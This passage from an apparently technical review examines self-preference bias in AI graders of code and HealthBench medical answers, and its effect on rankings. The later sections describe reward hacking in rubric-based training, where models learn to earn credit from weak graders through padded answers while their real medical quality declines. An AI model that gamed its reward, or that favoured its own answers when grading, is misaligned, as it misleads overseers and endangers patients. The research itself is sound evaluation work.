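On the instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios are above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant. Strong models rarely failed these tasks. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, is based on 7 wrong passes among 32 failures and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53.

The code results are much clearer. GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio even though it was the most accurate grader of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is so high partly because it almost never passed other models' faulty code. Llama 4 Scout wrongly passed 79% of its own failures, twice GPT-5's share, but its ratio is only 1.17 because it also passed 68% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5 still shows the most self-preference if the two shares are subtracted instead of divided, with a gap of 36 percentage points. The next largest gap is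 20 points, for Llama 4 Maverick.

On the instructions, the nine open models favoured their own answers much less when they judged criteria than when they chose between two answers. Giving one answer an overall score produced about as much self-preference as judging criteria did. Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more than judging all of them in one prompt. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure, but they did not test this.

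### Are GPT-5's mistakes just harder to see?

GPT-5 writes better code than the other models, so its mistakes may be subtler. A grader could then pass more of them without favouring GPT-5. Pombal and colleagues found some support for this. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were on solutions that were hard for the 12 graders as a group to judge, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

To control for difficulty, they grouped the solutions by how accurately the 12 graders had judged them and recalculated the ratio within each group. If difficulty alone explained the self-preference, each ratio would be close to 1. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 in the hardest of the four groups they highlight, 14.7 in the next and 7.4 in the third. In the easiest, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

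A second control used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120b and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used only 209 to 247 tests, so the intervals are wide, but all lie well above 1.

Difficulty therefore seems to explain part of the ratio of 20, but a large effect remains. Neither control rules out every other explanation, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle. For example, gpt-oss-120b passed GPT-5's failures about nine times as often as those of unrelated models, a higher ratio than for its own failures. GPT-5's errors may be unusually hard to spot, or the two OpenAI models may share misunderstandings.

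### HealthBench without an answer key

Because no program can decide whether a health answer meets a physician's criterion, Pombal and colleagues treated the majority vote of five graders as correct on HealthBench. Each grader came from a different developer: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They report that all five scored above 0.6 on the physicians' verdicts that OpenAI used to check its grader, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. The majority vote should be more accurate than most of the individual graders, but it still reflects the views of models rather than clinicians.

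By this standard, self-preference was weaker and less consistent than on code. The ratio was clearly above 1 for six graders, clearly below 1 for four and close to 1 for the other two. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, 1.54, because it wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models' failures.

The researchers also measured the effect on whole scores. They took the difference between a grader's score for a model and the majority-vote score, then subtracted that grader's average difference across all 12 models to remove its general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9.

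Gemma's bonus is larger than GPT-5's even though its ratio is only 1.16. Gemma wrongly passed 56% of its own failures and 48% of unrelated models' failures, so its small ratio reflects far more wrong verdicts. The bonus in points matters more than the ratio to anyone reading a leaderboard.

However, the points reflect a grader's leniency as well as self-preference. A grader that passes most criteria gives strong and weak models similar scores, which helps weak models even when they are unrelated to the grader. Gemma 3 12B, for example, raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 5.9 points and lowered GPT-5's by 8.1. Leniency cannot explain Gemma 3 4B's bonus to itself, because it raised the two Llama models by only 1.6 and 0.5 points, even though the majority vote scored them lower than Gemma 3 4B. It also raised the two larger Gemma 3 models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, so it seems to favour its whole family.

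The Llama models showed no self-preference on HealthBench, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.71. Scout raised its own score by 2.6 points, but the ten graders from other families raised it by an average of 2.5. Maverick lowered its own score by 0.2 points. Five of the 12 graders lowered their own scores, although Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of graders raising them. Only GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B showed large effects.

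### Why the majority vote may hide some of the bias

The reference is a majority vote that includes every model family, so it can conceal self-preference. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly passes its own answer and two of the other four voters also pass it, the majority verdict is a pass and the error is not counted. Pombal and colleagues argue that their HealthBench figures therefore understate self-preference.

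They checked this by rebuilding the reference for each grader without its own model family. The ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for gpt-oss-120b and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5, but barely changed for the other graders. The argument is therefore well supported for the OpenAI models but makes little difference for the others.

The vote could also make self-preference look too strong. Like the rankings of Ansari and colleagues, it counts GPT-5 as wrong when GPT-5 judges its own answer correctly but most of the other graders don't. Comparing GPT-5 only with models of similar quality lowered its ratio to 1.38, which suggests that quality accounts for some of the effect. To find out whether the rest is self-preference, physicians would have to judge the criteria where GPT-5 and the majority disagree.

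### Which criteria are most affected

Pombal and colleagues used a statistical model to find which criteria made self-preference worse. They fitted it to 211,872 verdicts on 400 HealthBench conversations, adjusting for each grader's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. Each figure below is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of a wrong pass when graders judge their own answers, beyond its effect on other models' answers. A value of 1 means no additional self-preference.

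| Feature of the criterion | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication theme | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referral theme | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health theme | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses theme | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative points | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Tests completeness | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.05 |
| Tests following instructions | 0.95 | 0.80 to 1.12 |

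The emergency result is the most worrying for patients, because a grader may credit its own answer with telling someone to go to hospital when it did not. The estimate for communication is larger but so imprecise that the true effect could be small. The estimate for negative points is fairly precise and small, at 8%. The researchers warn that their method makes the intervals around all these estimates slightly too narrow.

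HealthBench labels criteria by theme and, separately, by the quality they test. Criteria that test communication quality showed no more self-preference than criteria that test accuracy, and none of the other qualities differed clearly from accuracy either. The evidence that subjective criteria are more vulnerable to self-preference therefore comes only from the themes. Criteria about following instructions had the lowest estimated self-preference, which makes sense because they are usually easier to verify, but the difference could be due to chance.

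### Two tests that found no self-preference

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 as graders of each other's answers under a rubric. Luna gave its own answers 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886. Sonnet gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Both graders scored Sonnet slightly higher, Luna by the wider margin, which is the opposite of self-preference. As the paper acknowledges, the result is limited evidence about other graders because it covers only one model per family. It is consistent with the mixed results on HealthBench, where about half the graders did not favour themselves.

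*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also reports that frontier graders have no strong tendency to find fewer failures in their own family's answers than in other families' answers. But this comparison doesn't separate bias from answer quality, because a grader that favors a weak family may still report more failures for it than for a strong one.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how misleading the comparison can be. They had four open model families choose between pairs of answers to general prompts. When they compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi looked neutral, but this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. When they compared different graders' verdicts on the same family's answers, all four families received more support from their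 own grader, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. CAREBench's result is therefore weak evidence that its graders are impartial.

### Do graders recognise their own text?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for self-preference. The best known is that a grader favours its own writing because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which developers have long since replaced. The models summarised news articles, rated the summaries and, in separate prompts, tried to identify their own. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy.

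The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it. In another test, they put false author labels on the summaries. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as their own. On the other set, and with Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation did not prove that recognition causes self-preference.

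Later work overturned part of this. In a repeat of this experiment on news summaries, Roytburg and colleagues found no favouritism by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

Other later work supports a smaller role for recognition. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used questions about long stories, where one answer is known to be right. They replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. The five graders became worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer the wrong ones. The same edits had much less effect on graders that had written neither answer, and people rated the edited and original versions as equal in quality. Because the researchers changed the text and observed the result, this is better causal evidence than a correlation.

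In their next experiment, they had the grader rewrite its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the grader's style. This should have made the grader's own answer harder to recognise, but recognition and self-preference both increased. With no difference in style, the graders apparently relied on content and chose the answer that matched their own judgement of the question. Hiding a grader's style therefore cannot fully remove self-preference, because the grader still favours the same content as when it wrote its answer.

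The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the story task with three models, only Llama 4 Scout still showed a clear preference for its own answers. It gave 35% of its vote to its own wrong answers, but this was only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers.

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open graders whether they had written each answer. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the graders recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. Graders treated their own answers better when they recognised them, but even recognised health answers had almost no advantage over unrelated models' answers. It is also unclear whether recognition causes the better treatment, because a grader may be more likely to claim an answer it considers correct.

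Ansari and colleagues found that showing graders the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. If graders favoured their own answers mainly because they knew who had written them, showing the names should have increased it.

### Familiar wording

A grader might favour its own text because the wording is familiar, even if it does not recognise the text as its own. Researchers measure familiarity with *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model.

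Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea with eight early chatbots and 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. They measured GPT-4's self-preference as the difference between these rates, 0.52, which was the highest of the eight chatbots.

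Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the models they could examine favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and did so about equally whether or not the models had written it. They concluded that familiarity may cause self-preference. But they could not obtain perplexity for GPT-4, the grader with the strongest self-preference, so they had no direct evidence about that model.

Awuni and colleagues partly confirmed the explanation in 2026. The graders in their study graded answers from sibling models in the same family, but never their own. Text from the same family was about twice as probable per word fragment as text from other families. Allowing for this familiarity reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, while allowing for length, general similarity of style and human judgments of quality hardly changed it. The 61% is a statistical association, and the researchers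 caution against treating it as the share that familiarity causes. Something else, such as similar training, could make text both more probable and more favorably graded.

Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation when they compared graders' own answers with other models' answers of similar perplexity. Among the quarter of texts most familiar to the grader, the ratio was still 1.48 on code and 1.03 on HealthBench. That quarter is broad, though, so a grader's own answers may still have been the most familiar within it. The other three quarters contained too few of the graders' own answers for reliable results.

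*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines a related bias towards English answers over Chinese ones. Perplexity correlated only weakly to moderately with the grader's choices (about −0.3 to −0.4), and the preference for English remained when perplexity was equal. Familiar wording is probably one cause of self-preference, but the evidence does not support it as the only cause.

### Shared training data

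Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, and the small model may pick up habits that the larger one then rewards as a grader. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three larger models compare the trained copies.

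Their score measures how much a student gains when its own teacher is the grader. If a student wins 60% of comparisons with its teacher as grader and 40% with the other teacher, its average is 50% and its gain is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. The score is the average gain of the two students. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score was 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students. With GPT-4o and Llama as teachers, it was close to zero, so the effect depends on the pair of teachers.

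For Mistral student models, the gain was smaller when the grader was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the grader and the writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

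The graders' accuracy at recognising their own students' answers was around chance or below it, so this kind of favouritism does not require explicit recognition. Yet a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, which shows that the students had picked up distinctive features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting features had almost the same effect.

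A health model may be related to a grader from a different developer through its training data. DeShong and colleagues studied a dental hygiene coach trained on data written by Claude, so a Claude grader might favour the coach even though it is not a Claude model. Most developers do not publish enough about their training data for an outsider to check for such a link.

### Better answers and shared mistakes

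The simplest explanation is that strong graders prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and code, all with known right answers. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

Strong graders were usually right when they preferred their own answers. On mathematics, where exactly one answer was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when their own answer was wrong, they tended to prefer it more often than weaker models did.

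Roytburg and colleagues confirmed only part of the second finding. The same Qwen model gave its own wrong mathematical answers 54% of its vote, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, but this result is based on only 20 problems. For most of the other models, the preference on mathematics disappeared or became too small to distinguish from chance. These models had voted for wrong answers mainly because they could not solve the problems.

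Real quality therefore explains much of why strong graders choose their own answers so often, and weak grading explains many of their mistakes. Neither fully explains GPT-5's ratio on code, where a program had already shown that the solutions failed and GPT-5 was very good at catching other models' failures. The most likely additional cause is that GPT-5 misunderstands a problem in the same way when writing the code and when grading it. This also fits Mahbub and Feng's rewriting experiment, where graders chose the answer they agreed with.

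The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before grading reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that graders were less likely to choose their own wrong answers if they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues later found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased self-preference in the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the instruction tasks. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with reasoning, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6, meaning that a larger share of its remaining mistakes were in its own favour.

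## How one grader's errors change a ranking

A grader that favours its own answers may change a ranking, depending on how strongly it favours them, how far apart the models really are, and what other mistakes it makes. Random errors add noise that averages out over many criteria. Leniency toward every model raises most scores and narrows the gaps between them. Favouring one model can place it above a better one.

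### From error rates to scores

Suppose that, by clinicians' verdicts, an answering model meets a share p of its criteria. The grader fails a share m of the criteria that the model really meets and passes a share f of those it does not meet. On average, the grader then reports this pass rate:

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first part is credit the model earned, and the second is credit the grader gave by mistake. With a grader that has m = 0.05 and f = 0.15, Model A, whose true rate is 0.60, scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.63. Model B, whose true rate is 0.58, scores 0.614. Both scores are too high, but A is still ahead of B.

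Suppose B is the grader's own model, and the grader passes 25% of B's failures instead of 15%. B's score becomes 0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.656, and the order reverses.

| | True rate | Same errors for both | Grader favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Model B | 0.580 | 0.614 | 0.656 |
| Leader | A by 2.0 points | A by 1.6 points | B by 2.6 points |

A much smaller bias toward B would still erase A's lead, because B ties with A once the grader passes about 19% of B's failures. Pombal and colleagues measured a 4.6-point bonus for GPT-5 on HealthBench, which is larger than A's lead here.

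Rearranging the formula shows why leniency alone keeps the order:

observed rate = f + p(1 − m − f)

If m and f are the same for every model, each model's measured rate is the same linear function of its true rate. The slope is 1 − m − f, here 0.8, so A's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. The lead would reverse only if the grader were worse than chance.

The line also shows that a lenient grader changes different scores by different amounts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below f ÷ (m + f) and too low when it is above. For this grader, that value is 0.75. A model with a true rate of 0.30 scores 0.39, while one with a true rate of 0.90 scores 0.87.

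Published health scores follow the same pattern only roughly, because HealthBench weights its criteria and subtracts penalties. In the Inspect Evals rerun, using GPT-4o mini as the grader raised the scores of the weakest models and lowered those of the strongest. In *MeditronFO*, switching the grader to Gemma-4-31B raised one model's low score on the Hard set more than it raised that model's score on the full test.

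*MedPsy* (2026), which presents a line of small medical models, compares HealthBench scores from three graders. CompassJudger-2-32B gave the highest scores, Llama 3.3 70B lower ones and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, but all three ranked the released models in the same order. Among the candidates for the base model, GPT-OSS reversed the order of two closely matched versions of Qwen3-4B. The agreement on the released models suggests that general leniency did not affect their ranking, but all three graders could still share a preference for the same model.

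### Why more questions do not help

A longer test averages out the luck of which verdicts go wrong. It does not change m or f.

With 100 criteria per model and independent verdicts, the favoured model B comes out ahead only about twice as often as A, but with 10,000 it comes out ahead almost every time. The larger test therefore makes the wrong ranking more likely. A's score of 0.63 then has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.64, which excludes the true rate of 0.60. Lee and colleagues make the general point that, as the test grows, the only uncertainty left in a corrected score comes from the limited number of answers that people have labelled.

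Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three language models judged the 92 HealthBench criteria that one automated grader, Jev Noul, had misjudged. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. Such errors are not random, and averaging the graders' verdicts does not remove them.

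### Error rates differ between models

The reversal in the example requires f to differ between A and B. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much a grader's error rates vary between answering models on MMLU-Pro, a general test with known answers. Fiedler used the shrinking factor above, 1 − m − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one.

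| Grader and subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were far worse at judging Gemma 3's answers. The difference was almost the same for Mistral Large as for Gemma 4, which belongs to Gemma 3's family, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain it. Some models' mistakes are harder to catch, and this can distort a ranking just as favouritism can. In mathematics, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put them 4.6 points apart, with the wrong model ahead.

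*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) points to mistakes that graders share with answering models as one cause. On a set of general tests, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family, and underrated more accurate ones. The paper recommends measuring errors separately for every pair of grader and answering model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a grader's error rates on one AI agent system do not in general carry over to another.

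### A ranking of health answers that changed

In a real example from health, partly labeled by physicians, Afrasyab tested whether models notice when a patient or clinician has left out something important. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the last user message in each of the first 50 conversations of HealthBench Consensus. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it answered confidently as if nothing was missing.

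Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the 50 shortened conversations, and then all four graded all 200 answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash is smaller than the other models. Afrasyab had planned to use Gemini 3.1 Pro but ran into Google's limit on free requests.

| Share of answers graded as wrongly confident | GPT-5.5 as grader | Claude Opus 4.8 as grader | Grok 4.3 as grader | Gemini 3.5 Flash as grader | Average of the three outside graders |
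|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 was the only grader at first, and by its own verdicts it was wrongly confident in 14% of cases, second only to Opus. By the other three graders' verdicts, the figure was 30%, close to Gemini's.

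Afrasyab also removed each grader in turn from the full panel, and the order was always Opus, Grok, GPT-5.5, Gemini. Afrasyab concludes that the ranking is unstable only when GPT-5.5 is the sole grader. The table suggests that the ranking also changes when Gemini grades alone, because Gemini placed itself ahead of GPT-5.5, while the other three graders all put Gemini last.

### Separating favour from leniency

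The increase from 14% to 30% overstates GPT-5.5's bias toward its own answers. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient of the four graders, so removing it would make any model's results look worse.

The simplest adjustment subtracts the grader's general leniency, measured on other models' answers. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers and the other graders approved 70% of them, a gap of 16 points. On the other three models' answers, GPT-5.5 approved 83% on average and the other graders 78%. General leniency therefore accounts for about 5 points, leaving 11 that apply only to its own answers. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Opus. Grok's figure is positive even though it approved its own answers less often than the other graders did, because it was even stricter with the other models' answers.

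Afrasyab also fitted a statistical model to all of the roughly 800 verdicts, with terms for how good each answering model is, how lenient each grader is, and whether the two come from the same company. Across the four companies, a shared company multiplied the odds of approval by about 1.4 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.8). To check this, Afrasyab tried all 24 ways of pairing the four graders with the four models, treating each pair as if it shared a company. The true pairing gave the strongest effect, so the reported p-value is one in 24, or 0.04, which is the smallest this test can give.

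For GPT-5.5 alone, the estimate is larger, at about 1.7 times the odds, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.9, which includes 1, or no effect. The interval is wide because the sample is small. An adjusted gap of 11 points over 50 answers amounts to five or six answers, and a different set of conversations could easily have produced fewer. In 26 of the 50 conversations, most graders approved all four models' answers, so these conversations add little information about favouritism. An effect for GPT-5.5 is plausible, but the study was too small to confirm it.

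The study used one grader and one answering model from each company, so it also cannot show whether GPT-5.5 favours OpenAI's models in general or only its own way of answering.

### What the clinicians made of the same answers

Even without favouritism, the graders would still make mistakes. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the 200 answers without seeing which model had written them or how the graders had voted. The graders approved between 66% (Grok) and 84% (GPT-5.5) of these answers. The stricter clinician approved 52%, Afrasyab 54% and the more lenient clinician 70%.

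All four graders were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Compared with the other clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient, and Grok was slightly stricter. Whether the graders are too permissive therefore depends partly on which clinician's standard is right. Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians may follow different but defensible policies, one asking for more information before giving advice and the other giving conditional advice while admitting uncertainty.

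The labels give rough estimates of m and f. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 answers, and GPT-5.5 approved 17 of those, so f is about 0.71. GPT-5.5 rejected one of the 26 answers that the clinician approved, so m is about 0.04. The shrinking factor is then about 0.25, so a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 2.5 points. Using the more lenient clinician's labels, the factor is about 0.34. These estimates are rough because there are so few answers, but they suggest that leniency alone can hide most of a safety difference.

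Afrasyab also compared ways of combining the four graders.

| Answer passes if approved by | Wrong passes (of 24) | Wrong fails (of 26) | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four | 16 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
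| At least three of the four | 12 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four | 8 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Most of the outside graders | 12 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The wrong passes and wrong fails are measured against the stricter clinician. Requiring only two of the four graders to approve was hardly better than using GPT-5.5 alone. Requiring all four to approve halved the wrong passes, but using Grok alone nearly halved them too. The graders probably all err towards leniency, so combining them does little to correct it, and requiring unanimity helps mainly because it makes passing harder. Unanimity had no advantage when measured against the more lenient clinician. All the kappas have wide, overlapping intervals, and Afrasyab calls the comparison exploratory.

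The stricter clinician approved only two of the ten answers on which the graders split two to two or three to one in favour. A split vote may therefore help identify answers that a clinician should read.

The shortened conversations are another weakness. Afrasyab audited the 33 different prompts behind the 50 labelled answers. He found that 24 were cut off mid-word, 14 could still be answered from what was left, and seven were tasks such as rewriting text, where uncertainty is not the right response. One user's message ended "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini noted that the question seemed incomplete, guessed the rest and answered no, with advice on reducing harm. GPT-5.5 graded the answer as wrongly confident, but some clinicians would accept it.

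Faulty cuts also affected the ranking. An answer counted as a failure unless more than half of the graders approved it. By this measure, GPT-5.5 failed in 32% of all conversations and Grok in 26%, but each failed in 21% of the 28 conversations that Afrasyab considered clinical and truly incomplete. Opus was still best and Gemini worst. GPT-5.5's poor result may therefore be partly due to badly constructed questions, on which the graders also disagreed more often.

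Afrasyab wrote the paper alone, served as one of its three labellers, audited the cuts, and founded the company that funded the work. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the difference in leniency, which also appears when only the two independent clinicians' labels are used. No independent person has checked the audit.

### When the grader's verdicts become the reward

The errors considered so far affect how people see a model, but they can also change the model itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to each question, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Automatic checks supply the reward for mathematics and code, while for health answers developers increasingly use a grader with a rubric.

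Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions, using rubric-based grades as the reward. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. Qwen wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o mini graded them. In the simplest version, the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, much like a HealthBench score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4o mini was given the whole rubric and produced a single score from 1 to 10. This version beat training on scores given without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench.

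GPT-4o mini also graded that HealthBench test. If the model had learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini wrongly passes, its score would have risen because of them. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because models that the team trained on science questions also improved on a multiple-choice science test, where a grader has almost no role. But the HealthBench result cannot show how much of the medical gain is real. *Health-SCORE*, which also trains health models on rubric rewards, acknowledges that they may learn to exploit the rubric without giving better answers.

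A model benefits from a grader's mistakes only by chance during a test, but in training every wrong pass raises the reward, which makes similar answers more common and increases f.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, one with GPT-4o mini as the grader and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

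| | GPT-4o mini as training grader | GPT-OSS-120B as training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

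With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after step 200 while the HealthBench score given by GPT-4.1 fell. A developer watching only the reward would have kept training. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, learned the weak grader's errors at about the same rate. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

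The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the kinds of error were almost the same. In 36% of cases, the grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. For example, an answer that tells a patient to "ask about your fluids" might get credit for a warning against milk.

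Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. The panel of three graders preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 with training, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Mahmoud and colleagues note that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something and only 9% its absence. A model can earn points for presence by writing more, and each extra claim may be wrong. The grader may therefore apply the rubric correctly and still give a worse answer a higher reward.

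*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger decline in a different model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the grader and tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader. Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the general criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, its answers were about four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

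To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an item from the rubric without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase produced.

The paper attributes the fall in score mainly to adding up separate criteria, which lets easy points make up for a missing emergency referral. When the researchers kept the same criteria but gave credit only if a whole group of them was met, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9. Limiting answer length barely helped. These results only partly support the explanation, because no version of the reward brought the score back to 54.1 while the model was still learning much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an imperfect substitute for physicians, with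 a macro F1 of 0.62 against their verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. GPT-5.6 Luna gave much lower scores, but they also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4.

How serious the damage looked depended on the test grader. Scores on the physicians' criteria fell 8.2 points under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader, and 28.1 points under DeepSeek. Scores on the conversation-specific criteria rose 17.7 points under Doubao-lite and 5.5 under DeepSeek. Doubao-lite passed the answer and DeepSeek failed it on 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria before training and on about 45% after.

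This is the same bias toward one model described at the start of the section, except that the favoured model can come from outside the grader's family if it learned from a related grader. The bias also affected the ranking of training methods. The researchers' own method groups the criteria and adds conditions for failure. On the conversation-specific criteria, DeepSeek scored this method above ordinary rubric training, 35.0 to 32.1. Doubao-lite scored ordinary training higher, 55.8 to 55.3, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

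## Panels, exclusion rules and correction with clinician labels

Researchers have four main ways to limit the damage from one grader's errors, and each works on a different kind of error.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several graders in a panel | One grader's quirks, including part of its self-preference | Mistakes and leniency that the graders share | A full set of model calls for every grader |
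| Barring a model's relatives from grading it | Preference for the grader's own family | General leniency and shared mistakes | Models face different graders |
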